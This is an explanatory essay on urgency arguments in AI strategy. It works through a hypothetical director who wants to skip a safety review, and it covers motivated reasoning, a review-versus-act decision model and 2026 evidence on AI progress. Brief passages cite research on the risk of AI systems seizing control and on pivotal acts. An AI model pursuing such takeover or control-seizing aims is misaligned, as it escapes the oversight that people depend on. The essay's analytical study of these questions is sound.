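# Urgency and Motivated Reasoning in Arguments about AI Strategy

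## What is a closing-window argument, and what makes reasoning motivated?

A closing-window argument is an argument that someone must act soon, before an option disappears. These arguments are common in debates about AI strategy, meaning how companies and governments ought to develop, share and regulate artificial intelligence. They usually come with a licensed step, which is an action that would normally be unacceptable or have serious drawbacks but that the urgency supposedly permits.

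In a hypothetical case, the director of an AI laboratory tells the board that a rival is six months behind. An outside team was about to spend four months testing the laboratory's new model for dangerous behaviour, but the director says there is no time for that now and the board should skip the review. The director argues that whoever releases first will set the terms on which everyone else works, and that it had better be a laboratory that cares about safety.

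The director may be right. But the argument, once written out, needs five premises:

1. The option exists: releasing first really would let a laboratory set terms for the others.
2. The option will close by some date: in six months the rival will have caught up.
3. The proposed action uses the option: releasing now, without the review, is a way of setting those terms.
4. The action will do good: this laboratory's terms would be better than the rival's, by enough to outweigh any harm the release does.
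5. The normal check costs more than it is worth: the laboratory would lose more by waiting for the reviewers than it would gain from anything they might find.

"This is urgent" supports only the claim on the list about the closing date. Even if the board confirmed that the six-month figure is exact, it still would not know whether other companies follow the terms of whoever released first, or whether this laboratory's terms are any good. It also would not know that the review takes too long. A four-month review would leave two months of the lead, and the director has offered no evidence that setting terms takes longer than that.

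The best-known argument of this kind comes from outside AI. In the ticking bomb scenario, a terrorist in custody knows how to stop an imminent attack, and only torture will make him talk. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Defusing the Ticking Bomb Scenario* (2007) lists ten assumptions behind this story. Besides imminence, they include that the attack is real, that the prisoner has the information, that torture will extract it in time, that no other method or precaution would work, and that the case will not often recur. The pamphlet also notes that the attack must be far enough off for someone to prevent it, yet too close for an evacuation to save people. The director likewise needs a deadline late enough for the release to accomplish something but too early for the reviewers to finish. The Association campaigns for a prohibition it considers absolute, and hardly anyone thinks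 of a safety review that way, so its verdict does not carry over to AI, though its practice of writing out the assumptions does.

American criminal law, which does let some emergencies excuse a crime, separates the elements in a similar way. The Ninth Circuit's *Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, has four main elements. The defendant must have faced a choice of evils and chosen the lesser, reasonably acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected the conduct to prevent it, and had no other reasonable legal alternative. The defendant must offer evidence for all four before a jury can consider the defence, and must then show that each is more likely true than not, so proving imminence alone is not enough. Schwartz, in the University of Chicago Law Review, calls this definition typical of federal law, although no single definition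 holds across the country.

People also say "urgent" when they mean "important". Importance is the size of what is at stake, whereas urgency is how quickly the chance of affecting it shrinks while one waits. A sale that ends at midnight is urgent but trivial, while the design of a pension system is very important but can usually wait a month. The just-war doctrine of supreme emergency requires both urgency and importance, since it allows a country to attack civilians only if the danger it faces is imminent and unusually devastating. People arguing about AI easily confuse the two, because the stakes they describe go as high as human extinction, which makes any delay sound reckless. But large stakes do not bring a deadline closer, and they also make checks more valuable. If the director's model could do enormous harm, that is a reason to want the review as well as a reason to want a careful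 laboratory in front.

### Motivated reasoning, lies, conflicts of interest and mistakes

Suppose the board now learns that the director had wanted to release the model for months, finds the reviewers tiresome, and owns shares that will rise when it is released. None of this appears in the five premises, but it makes the board suspicious, and the board could suspect several different things.

Motivated reasoning is sincere reasoning in which a wish for some conclusion biases how a person searches for and weighs evidence. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), gave the account on which much later work builds. In this account, people try to construct a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. Their wish affects which memories and rules of inference come to mind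 as they construct the case. They do not notice this influence, or realize that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to, so they keep what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity". The motive can be any preference about the outcome of the reasoning, not only a financial one.

In *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner*, the philosopher Josh May recalls wanting to keep eating meat without alienating his family or standing out at dinner parties. Saying that he liked steak would not have impressed his fellow ethicists, so he found arguments that might, without realising at the time what he was doing. People who care about the truth can still reason this way. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat the desire to be accurate and the desire for a particular answer as separate goals that one person can hold at once.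 They reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases in which the desire for a particular answer dominates.

Lying differs from motivated reasoning because a liar does not believe what he says. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, on which to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A director who says a rival is six months behind is lying if he knows the gap is two years, but not if he has come to believe the six-month figure, however wrong it is. Private emails that match the public statement are therefore strong evidence that the director is not lying, but they do nothing to rule out motivated reasoning, since a motivated reasoner says the same thing in private.

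A conflict of interest is a fact about someone's situation, and it can exist without any bad reasoning. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which concerns medicine, defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or professional advancement, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as the welfare of patients. The director's shares create a conflict of interest even if the six-month estimate is scrupulous. A colleague without shares may have no financial conflict and still reason badly because they long to be first. Rules on conflicts of interest focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, and the National Academies deny that it is necessarily more corrupting. They also explain that such rules address circumstances rather than motives because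 outsiders can seldom establish a motive reliably, and seriously trying to would be slow and intrusive.

An outsider can often see when a claim is convenient, meaning that it permits something the person making it already wanted or would gain from. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, an essay written for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers), gives a fictional example. Oliver argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. His friend Eleanor replies that she is mainly interested in human welfare, and Oliver announces that the opera is best for that too. Eleanor can't work out how he reached the new claim just from seeing how well it suits him, and he may insist that he looked into the matter honestly before he became attached to opera.

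An honest mistake is the hardest of these to tell from motivated reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives two examples. Sam mishears a forecast and tells Joan that the day will be sunny. Allison believes, against most of the evidence she has, that her daughter has no learning difficulties, because the alternative frightens her. Both are sincere, but only Allison's belief depends on a wish. In real disputes the two causes are usually mixed, because people tend to already believe what they would like to be true. Someone who readily accepts welcome news may do so because they want it to be true, or just because it fits their earlier beliefs. Hutmacher and colleagues call this observational equivalence, and they think it plausible that most bias involves both. A director who had spent ten years watching competitors catch up faster than expected would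 read a vague report about the rival as a warning, and so would one who wanted to be rid of the reviewers.

### A motivated claim can be true

None of these suspicions, even if confirmed, would show how far behind the rival is. Philosophers usually describe self-deception as involving a false belief, but motivated reasoning doesn't require one, and somebody who searches in a lopsided way can still reach the right answer. C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that a man is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly, a habit he thought common enough to need a name. In the passage, which Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis compares checking a belief to checking a sum. One has to work through the figures rather than speculate about the wishes of whoever did the sum. Psychology can help explain an error after somebody has found it.

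This rule seems right for arguments but too strict for testimony. If the director shares the evidence, the board can assess it directly. If the six-month figure rests on a confidential source, or on an impression from a conversation at a conference, the board has little besides the director's word, so it matters a good deal how the director came to believe it. *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* makes roughly the same distinction. Inferring from Oliver's bias that he is wrong, or that his arguments are unsound, would be the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim by its origin. But people ordinarily treat someone's assertion of a claim as some evidence for it, and bias weakens that evidence. The essay's example is a religious apologist who sets out the case for God. Even a listener who finds her case persuasive should discount it somewhat, because she has probably slanted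 what she chose to present. Such discounting removes support that the speaker's word had given a claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is false.

### The AI debate and its licensed steps

In arguments about AI, the closing date usually depends on a forecast. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated ability. That ability is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Writers define AGI differently, so two people who both say "five years" may be predicting different things. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and its speed affects how much a lead helps. A laboratory six months ahead could finish a takeoff that lasts weeks before its rival starts, but the same lead may hardly matter if takeoff lasts decades. The director in the invented case runs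 a frontier developer, the term for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models.

Closing-window arguments are often used to justify racing, secrecy and skipping review. Racing means developing AI faster than one would otherwise think wise, because a rival might get there first. Secrecy means withholding research, plans or evidence of the threat itself from people who would normally see them. Skipping review means going ahead without the usual tests, consultation or approval. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the American atomic bomb project and the later fear of a Soviet missile build-up, draws lessons for AGI that include making sure there is a race and taking care when people emphasise secrecy.

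People who want strict regulation of AI can argue this way too. A campaigner might say that legislators must act this session, before the companies become too powerful to control, and must therefore pass a bill without the usual hearings. That argument depends on the same five premises as the director's.

Secrecy and skipped reviews exclude the people best placed to test the claim of urgency. If the director keeps the intelligence about the rival confidential and skips the reviews, hardly anyone outside the laboratory can check whether six months was right. Racing can also make the claim come true, since a rival who sees the laboratory hurrying may hurry as well.

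A listener in this position has two kinds of evidence. Object-level evidence is about the claim itself, such as the rival's published results or the computing power it has bought. The other kind is about the person making the claim, including how convenient the claim is for them. The listener must combine the two to decide what to conclude when someone asserts urgency and would like what it permits. The listener may be a board member, a regulator, or even the director, who can ask the same question about their own convenient beliefs.

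## When is it right to hurry?

Hurrying is sometimes right. A surgeon who finds a burst artery does not wait for a second opinion, because the patient would die before it arrived. Before deciding how much to distrust the director, the board needs to know which facts would justify skipping the review, no matter who proposed it. A simple model of the choice helps identify those facts.

### Reviewing first or acting now

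Suppose that an action is worth V if it is sound and costs L if it has a serious flaw, and that the chance of a flaw is p. A review catches a flaw, if there is one, with chance r, and nobody then takes the action. The window stays open through the review with chance s. If it closes, the action is no longer possible and yields nothing. The expected value of each choice, meaning the average over its possible outcomes weighted by their probability, is:

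- Acting now: (1 − p)V − pL
- Reviewing first: s[(1 − p)V − p(1 − r)L]

The review reduces the expected loss because only the flaws it misses do harm. But the action has value only if the window is still open, so s multiplies everything in the brackets.

With invented figures of V = 100, L = 300, p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, and a review that lasts three months, acting now is worth 90 − 30 = 60. Reviewing first is worth s × (90 − 15) = 75s, so the review is the better choice if s is above 0.8.

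Converting that threshold into a length of time requires an assumption about how the window closes. The simplest is a constant rate, meaning that a window that is still open has the same chance of closing each month. Then s equals e^(−3/T), where T is the expected length of the window in months, and s exceeds 0.8 when T is longer than about 13 months. If the expected window is 24 months, it has an 88% chance of outlasting the review, and reviewing first is worth about 66. If it is 6 months, the chance falls to 61% and reviewing first is worth about 45, so it is better to act at once.

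The 13-month threshold moves a great deal when the other figures change:

| Change to the example | Expected window above which the review wins |
|---|---|
| None | about 13 months |
| The chance of a flaw is 5% | about 33 months |
| The chance of a flaw is 20% | about 3 months |
| A flaw costs 50 instead of 300 | about 103 months |
| The review catches 90% of flaws | about 8 months |
| The review takes one month | about 4½ months |

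Two board members who agree about the closing date may still disagree about the review, because one puts the chance of a flaw at 5% and the other at 20%. If that chance is above 25%, acting without a review is worse than doing nothing, however close the deadline. But if a flaw would be easy to undo, it is usually right to go ahead and fix things later. A company that can withdraw a faulty product the same afternoon has little reason to spend three months checking it. It has more reason to check a model before publishing the weights (the numbers that make it work), because it cannot take them back.

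With a six-month expected window, a three-month review is worse than acting at once, but a one-month review that caught as many flaws would be slightly better, at about 63 against 60 for acting at once. The board should therefore ask whether the reviewers could finish sooner before it considers skipping the review.

Some of the model's assumptions favour review, and others favour hurrying. The model assumes that the laboratory drops the action if the reviewers find a flaw. If the laboratory could repair such flaws at once, the threshold would fall from 13 months to about 10. The model also assumes that the review costs nothing and never rejects a sound action. If the reviewers wrongly rejected one sound action in ten, the threshold would rise to about 31 months. The action is assumed to keep its full value until the window shuts, which favours review if a lead loses value each month. V and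 L are both measured against not acting, so someone who thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster should use a larger V and a smaller L than someone who does not.

The constant closing rate is the assumption most likely to mislead. If the rival will catch up in exactly six months, a three-month review carries no risk of missing the window, so s is 1 and reviewing first is worth 75, provided the remaining three months are enough to carry out the plan. If six months is only an average, and the rival might catch up next week or in two years, reviewing first is worth 45. "We have six months" is therefore a reason to review first if it gives a fixed date, but a reason to act now if it gives an average, and the board should ask the director which it is.

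### Planning for an early arrival

The timelines behind most AI deadlines are very uncertain, so someone can have good reason to prepare for AGI arriving soon while thinking it will probably arrive later.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, set out the argument in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015). Suppose nobody knows when the world will need a solution to some problem. If the date is early, less work will have been done by then. Each extra year of work usually helps less than the year before, so an extra year is worth more if the date is early. Cotton-Barratt adds that people can see more clearly what would be useful if AI comes soon than if it comes in thirty years.

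Suppose there is a 20% chance of an early date and an 80% chance of a late one. Researchers will have done a combined 100 years of work by the early date or 1,000 by the late one, and the value of one more year is inversely proportional to that total. A year aimed at the early case is then worth 0.2/100, and a year aimed at the late case is worth 0.8/1,000. The next year of work should therefore go to the early case, where it is worth two and a half times as much, even though that case is four times less likely.

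Such a researcher is being consistent, and a listener who takes the research plan as a forecast will misread it. But the researcher should still say "20%" when asked how likely an early date is. The argument also doesn't justify skipping a review, because that decision depends on all the possible dates. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the expected window is 6 months and an 80% chance that it is 60. In the example above, reviewing first is then worth about 66, more than acting now. A planner who began by aiming research at the early case, and came to assume that case would happen, would calculate a value of 45 instead and skip the review by mistake.

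Whether the early case offers the best opportunities is also disputed. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" here means how much good a given effort would do if a particular timeline is right, leaving aside how likely that timeline is. Forethought accepts that fewer people will have prepared for a short timeline and that it carries a higher risk of AI systems seizing control, but argues that more time would let people concerned about AI accumulate money, train researchers and understand the problem better. It estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate the community's resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035.

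Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. How good it is may also depend on the timeline, which Forethought thinks people have neglected. On a short timeline, a handful of people are more likely to end up with most of the power, while on a long one authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence. The note estimates that a future without a takeover is worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as reducing it by up to one and a half points on the 2027 one.

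Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers, who can start work immediately, meet that condition. Funders probably do not, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For work on making the future better in other ways, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, timelines of ten years or more look best. Forethought presents these conclusions as rough and tentative, and the 30–50% figure in particular depends on contestable judgements about which futures are good. Its division by type of work is more useful than the figure, because the possibility of short timelines can be a good reason for an engineer to change jobs this month but a poor reason for a foundation to spend its whole endowment.

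### How much normal practice to suspend

People in a hurry give up more than the review. Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022) addresses people who had put parts of their ordinary lives on hold because they regarded AI risk as an emergency. Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, offers two principles.

Whether it is right to hurry depends partly on the time-scale. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, running up debts or calling in favours, but each leaves them with less to draw on later. Skipping a night's sleep makes sense if the job has to be finished in five hours. If the job will take a year, they will probably get more done by sleeping.

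It also matters how well one knows what would solve the problem. Someone who will certainly lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what the money is for, and it may be worth working exhausting hours at a dull job to get it. But when someone faces a danger without knowing what would avert it, generally useful things such as health, friendships, wide knowledge and a habit of noticing new things are more likely to help than whatever they would gain by sacrificing them. This holds even if the danger is great and close.

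The surgeon has minutes to act and knows what to do, so both principles favour dropping everything else. Salamon thought AI risk was different because the most dangerous period might come within a couple of years or after more than thirty, and people had a poor understanding of how to address it. She concluded that most people should avoid burning themselves out over it, though doing so might be worthwhile for a few with unusually good plans. Her conclusion rested more on this poor understanding than on the timescale, so news that AI is moving faster would not by itself overturn it.

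Salamon was writing about individuals, but the principles extend fairly naturally to institutions. A laboratory's review process, its staff's willingness to report bad news and its reputation for keeping promises are general abilities too. They are useful against dangers that nobody has yet identified, and they take years to rebuild. In the model, a poor map means a high chance of a flaw, and a review is most valuable when that chance is high. But reviewers who have no idea what to look for will not catch much. A laboratory in that position might do better to wait than to commission a review, unless waiting is also dangerous.

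### How fast is AI moving?

The director's claim also depends on facts about the pace of AI, and in late 2026 the companies themselves released an unusual amount of evidence about it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Language models begin their training by learning to predict text, and the loss measures how badly they do it, so lower is better. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the same quantity.)

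In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 (2022) for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. All 13 were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

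That striking change does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast, because pretraining is only one stage of training. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for good answers and does much to teach it to solve problems and write code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that the loss does not measure this stage at all. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, although the models were almost three years apart and the later one was far more capable. Because capabilities grew while the loss barely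 changed, a rapid change in the loss is a poor guide to how fast they are growing now.

The break may also have been a single jump. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. In March 2026, around the time of the break, it had a model code-named Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas at once, and then used up a compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that it had not yet been able to use. If so, the steep section of the line reflects a company catching up, and the line will flatten out. The commenter does not claim to be certain, but calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", and it fits the timing well. The next few models should show whether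 it is right.

The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break, and takes the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating. Other measures conflict. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested which of several curves best predicted held-back data, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But two capability indices, ECI and MCI, show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site.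 To explain this mismatch, METR researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use the extra text they produce while working on a problem.

Some closing-window arguments depend on the more specific claim that AI has begun to speed up AI research itself. If each advance sped up the next, a small lead could quickly become a large one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report that accompanied a new model in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it found that AI was automating some components of the research while people remained involved. The two findings are compatible because speeding up one step of a process does not speed up the rest. If writing code took half of a project's time and AI made the coding ten times faster, the whole project would go less than twice as fast.

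At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help in these ways without yet producing a significant overall speed-up, so his statement may not conflict with the safety report. The situation may also have changed in the intervening weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have spoken more loosely in an interview than the company did in its report. The report is better evidence about end-to-end speed, but it covers only one company, and METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress there had sped up.

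This evidence makes it likely that AI is improving faster than it was a few years ago. It is much less clear whether the rate seen since February will last, or how much of it comes from AI doing the research. A board should not dismiss the director's talk of speed as hype, but it would be a mistake to plan on OpenAI's steep trend continuing for several years.

### What a fast pace leaves open

Even if the board accepted the highest estimate of the pace, it would not know when the director's window closes, because that depends on the distance between two companies, not on how fast the field is moving. A six-month lead shrinks to three months if the laboratory and its rival both double their speed, but it grows if only the laboratory does. The same is true of America's lead over China, which one cannot infer from OpenAI's loss figures.

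Fast progress may even weaken the director's claim that the first release will set the terms for everyone else. When a better model comes out every few months, each one has less time to set any terms. The pace of progress also has no bearing on whether this laboratory's terms would be better than the rival's.

Faster progress can weaken or strengthen the case for reviewing first. Suppose it shortens the expected window in the model from 24 months to 12. Reviewing first is then worth about 58, slightly less than the 60 for acting now, which seems to support the director. But developers who move faster also have less time to understand each AI model before they release it. If that raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 15%, reviewing first is worth about 49 and acting now only 40.

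Pachocki drew a very different lesson from the steep line than the director would. He too argued from urgency, but for going slower. He wrote that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but that agreeing on shared safety measures was urgent enough to outweigh this. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on the loss and, as Kaplan summarises the plan, cross each one only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor their models. According to Lorica, Anthropic responded that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

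## Why might people believe in urgency that suits them?

The evidence about the pace of AI is mixed enough that an informed person could defend a wide range of closing dates, so someone who would welcome an early date can usually find respectable support for one. Psychologists and political scientists have described several ways people come to hold such beliefs sincerely. Most of the experiments tested volunteers on matters such as coffee, quiz games and climate policy, so applying the results to a laboratory director takes some extrapolation.

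### Building a case for a welcome conclusion

In Kunda's account, people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. She and a colleague, Klein, tested this in 1989 with a history quiz. Participants expected to play either with or against a man, and first saw a sample of his answers, all correct. Those who expected him as a partner rated him better at history than those who expected him as an opponent. The future opponents still rated him above average, but they thought luck mattered more in the quiz than the future partners did, and they expected the average student to do better at it. Both beliefs make a perfect score less impressive.

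The director's wishes might influence belief in the same indirect way. The director would find it hard to deny that safety reviews find flaws, but could more easily come to think that these reviewers are slow, that the last flaw they found was trivial, or that the rival's new model is better than it looks.

Another experiment that Kunda describes is closer to the director's situation, because it gave people a reason to want less evidence. She and Sanitioso asked participants how many athletic contests they would want to watch before predicting the final rankings for the season. Only those who expected watching to be hard work relied on the principle that several contests predict much better than one. This principle is statistically sound, and it let them stop early, because if accuracy rises steeply over the first few contests, a few are enough. Kunda cautions that these participants may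 simply have thought harder about the problem, and would have used the principle even if it had been unhelpful.

Wanting something can also affect how likely it seems. In a 1951 study, children knew how many picture cards a pack contained, but more of them expected to draw one when it would win them a point than when it would lose them a point. Kunda suggests that in most studies of this kind, the wish may change how people interpret a probability without changing the number itself. If so, two people could agree that there is a 20% chance of AGI within three years, but one would call that a serious possibility and the other would call it unlikely, depending on what each wanted to do.

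### Judging a problem by its remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the usual remedy. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then evaluated either regulation, such as a carbon tax, or free-market measures, such as new green technology. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of the Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

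The experiments each had between 120 and 188 participants. If half were Republicans, divided equally between the two remedies, each percentage comes from only 30 to 47 people. A gap of 33 points would then be hard to explain by chance, but the true gap could be from about 10 points to more than 50. The researchers also wanted larger samples.

Campbell and Kay found a similar effect among people who favoured gun control. Those who read that looser gun laws would reduce violent home break-ins thought break-ins were less common than did those who read that tighter laws would reduce them. Duke Today describes this as people playing down a problem when they dislike the remedy. A column in the Bangor Daily News, *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), describes the same result as liberals worrying more about intruders when gun control is the answer.

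The column describes the reverse of solution aversion, in which people believe in a problem because they like the remedy. The board suspects this of the director, who wanted to release the model anyway. But comparing two remedies can't show how much of the difference comes from disliking one and how much from liking the other. If 55% of Republicans would have accepted the temperature figure with no remedy attached, then regulation lowered acceptance and the free market had no effect. If only 22% would have, then the free market raised acceptance. To find out, researchers would need a third group that read about the problem alone.

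The reverse is plausible, since Kunda's experiments show that people favour many kinds of welcome conclusions, but these comparisons do not test it directly. They also concern how important a problem is, not how urgent it is.

Outside the laboratory, researchers have even more difficulty telling which belief came first. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked more than a thousand Americans about climate change and a policy to limit it. Among Democrats, Republicans and independents, those who believed more strongly in climate change supported the policy more. The researchers point out that dislike of the policy could have weakened belief in climate change, or weaker belief could have reduced support for the policy. A survey showing that people who expect AGI soon also favour racing would be equally ambiguous.

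### Solutions that wait for a problem

A proposal can predate the emergency it answers without its author being biased. The political scientist John Kingdon described how this happens in government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He drew on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems and solutions arise largely independently. The model's inventors wrote of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". In passages reprinted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon writes that people develop solutions out of self-interest, for example to keep their jobs or expand their unit, and carry them from one decision to the next.

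Policy entrepreneurs, the people who work to promote such solutions, wait for a policy window, an often brief period when a problem has officials' attention and the politics are favourable. Kingdon compares them to surfers waiting for a big wave. Policy & Politics' *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018) advises having a solution ready and then looking for problems, because once people notice a problem it is too late to start designing a solution.

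This is often good advice. An epidemiologist who has argued for a vaccine stockpile for ten years should bring out the plan when an outbreak begins, and she is right that it is urgent even though the urgency suits her. But Kingdon's account does mean that listeners hear a skewed selection of claims. When a rival laboratory makes an advance, the people who speak up will mostly be those whose existing plans it helps, while others wait for a different event. Even if every speaker is honest, the board may come away with too strong an impression that the advance calls for drastic action.

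Critics of AI may also find problems to fit their solutions. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues argue that both AI executives and the intellectuals who oppose them are prone to motivated reasoning. They note that data centres existed for decades, but that environmental worry about them surged only after people came to dislike AI for other reasons. This timing fits Kingdon's pattern but is weak evidence of bias. They also cite a projection that AI's environmental toll will double or triple within five years, which could alarm someone who had no prior dislike of AI.

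### Public-spirited reasons for taking power

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, suggests that humans may have evolved to think themselves morally better than those in charge, to take power for what they sincerely believe is everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves, even without planning to. This tendency would have evolved because ancestors who had it left more descendants.

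If that is right, an ambitious person will often feel that taking power would help everyone, whether or not it would. Suppose taking power would help in one case in twenty, and people always have this feeling in those cases. If they also have it in half of the other cases, the feeling is right only about one time in ten. If they have it in just 5% of the others, it is right about half the time.

Yudkowsky concludes that people should follow a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the group, even when cheating would benefit the group. He defends the rule by its results, arguing that people with unreliable judgement do less harm by following it than by deciding case by case.

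The evolutionary premise is the least secure. Yudkowsky introduces it with "may have evolved", but later calls corruption by power a specific biological adaptation without giving evidence. The conclusion about feelings does not depend on this premise. If people find public-spirited reasons too easily, those reasons are weaker evidence, whether the cause is evolution, the process Kunda describes, or something else.

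The premise that such people are sincere has better support. In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2023) argues that party loyalty unconsciously leads citizens to defend their party's interests while believing what they say. He is writing about politically engaged citizens, and his theory is contested. If it extends to companies and movements, someone without personal ambition could still overrate the case for giving power to their own side. For example, a director who says that "a laboratory that cares about safety" should lead in AI may be thinking of colleagues they admire.

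Yudkowsky's argument also requires that power taken for good reasons usually turns out badly. He appeals to "historical statistics" but gives none. Estimating a rate would require counting not only the revolutionaries who became tyrants, who come to mind easily, but also the people who seized power, did what they had promised and gave it up. Without that rate, nobody can say whether the feeling is right one time in ten or half the time.

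The argument also depends on the direction of the bias. Yudkowsky accepts that creatures who overestimated how much their own gains harmed others would need the opposite rule. Some people in institutions may be more like these creatures. An official who will be blamed for an accident, but not for a delay, can easily find sincere reasons to wait, and the board should discount those reasons too.

The rule against seizing power does not forbid the director's proposal to skip a safety review. It comes closer to forbidding the plan to set terms for every other developer, and closer still to forbidding a "pivotal act", in which one group would use advanced AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system.

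### The attraction of emergencies

Some people may welcome an emergency whatever the remedy. A reader who commented on Salamon's *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* admitted being drawn to situations where every move is forced. In a fire, nobody feels awkward, doubts what to do, or has to take responsibility for difficult trade-offs. Salamon suspected, without much confidence, that some people turn to AI risk hoping it will shake them out of stale habits and obligations and show them what they care about. If so, even people who dread advanced AI could have a motive for believing that it is close.

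The commenter also noticed that convincing people that an issue is an emergency can draw a lot of effort and attention from them at once. Claims of emergency therefore tend to spread further than their accuracy warrants, and the commenter came to believe that real emergencies were rarer than they had seemed. This evidence is one person's introspection and another's guess, so it describes a recognisable temptation but doesn't show how common it is.

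Experimental evidence suggests that hurry itself makes reasoning worse. Kunda cites work by Kruglanski, Freund and colleagues in 1983 and 1985 on three common errors: giving too much weight to the first things one learns about a person, letting ethnic stereotypes affect the marking of essays, and sticking too close to an initial number when estimating a probability. Participants made fewer of these errors when they expected to have their judgements evaluated or to have to justify them. Time pressure made the errors worse, and Kruglanski and Freund explained this by arguing that it makes people want a conclusion, whatever it is.

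The studies show that hurried people make careless errors, but not that they lean further towards what they want. Kunda's account could predict that haste increases this bias or reduces it, since a hurried person has less time to find contrary evidence but also less time to construct a justification. Carelessness alone is still enough to help the director, because a board that must decide tonight will probably give too much weight to the first figure it heard, six months.

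The board can't easily correct this afterwards either. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, telling people they would have to justify their judgements reduced bias only if he told them before they saw the evidence. Kunda suspected that high stakes could even make bias worse when people already want a particular answer, because they would work harder to justify it, but nobody had seriously tested this by 1990.

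### Could unbiased people produce the same results?

Observational equivalence, the difficulty of telling the effect of a wish from the effect of an earlier belief, has been the main objection to this research since the 1970s. Suppose a consultant reports that a rival is catching up. The consultant is either well informed and always right, or guessing and right half the time, and two board members think these equally likely. Before the report, one thought there was an 80% chance that the rival was close, and the other thought 20%. By the ordinary rules of probability, the first should now be 62% confident that the consultant is well informed, and the second only 29%. To an observer, each would seem to judge the consultant by whether the report suited them, although neither wanted a particular answer.

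The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this objection in 2019 to research on attitudes to climate change. People may also differ in which sources they trust or what information reaches them. Williams, who believes that partisan bias is real, concedes that the usual replies to these critics fail. He also cites a growing number of studies in which partisans changed their minds when they saw good counter-evidence.

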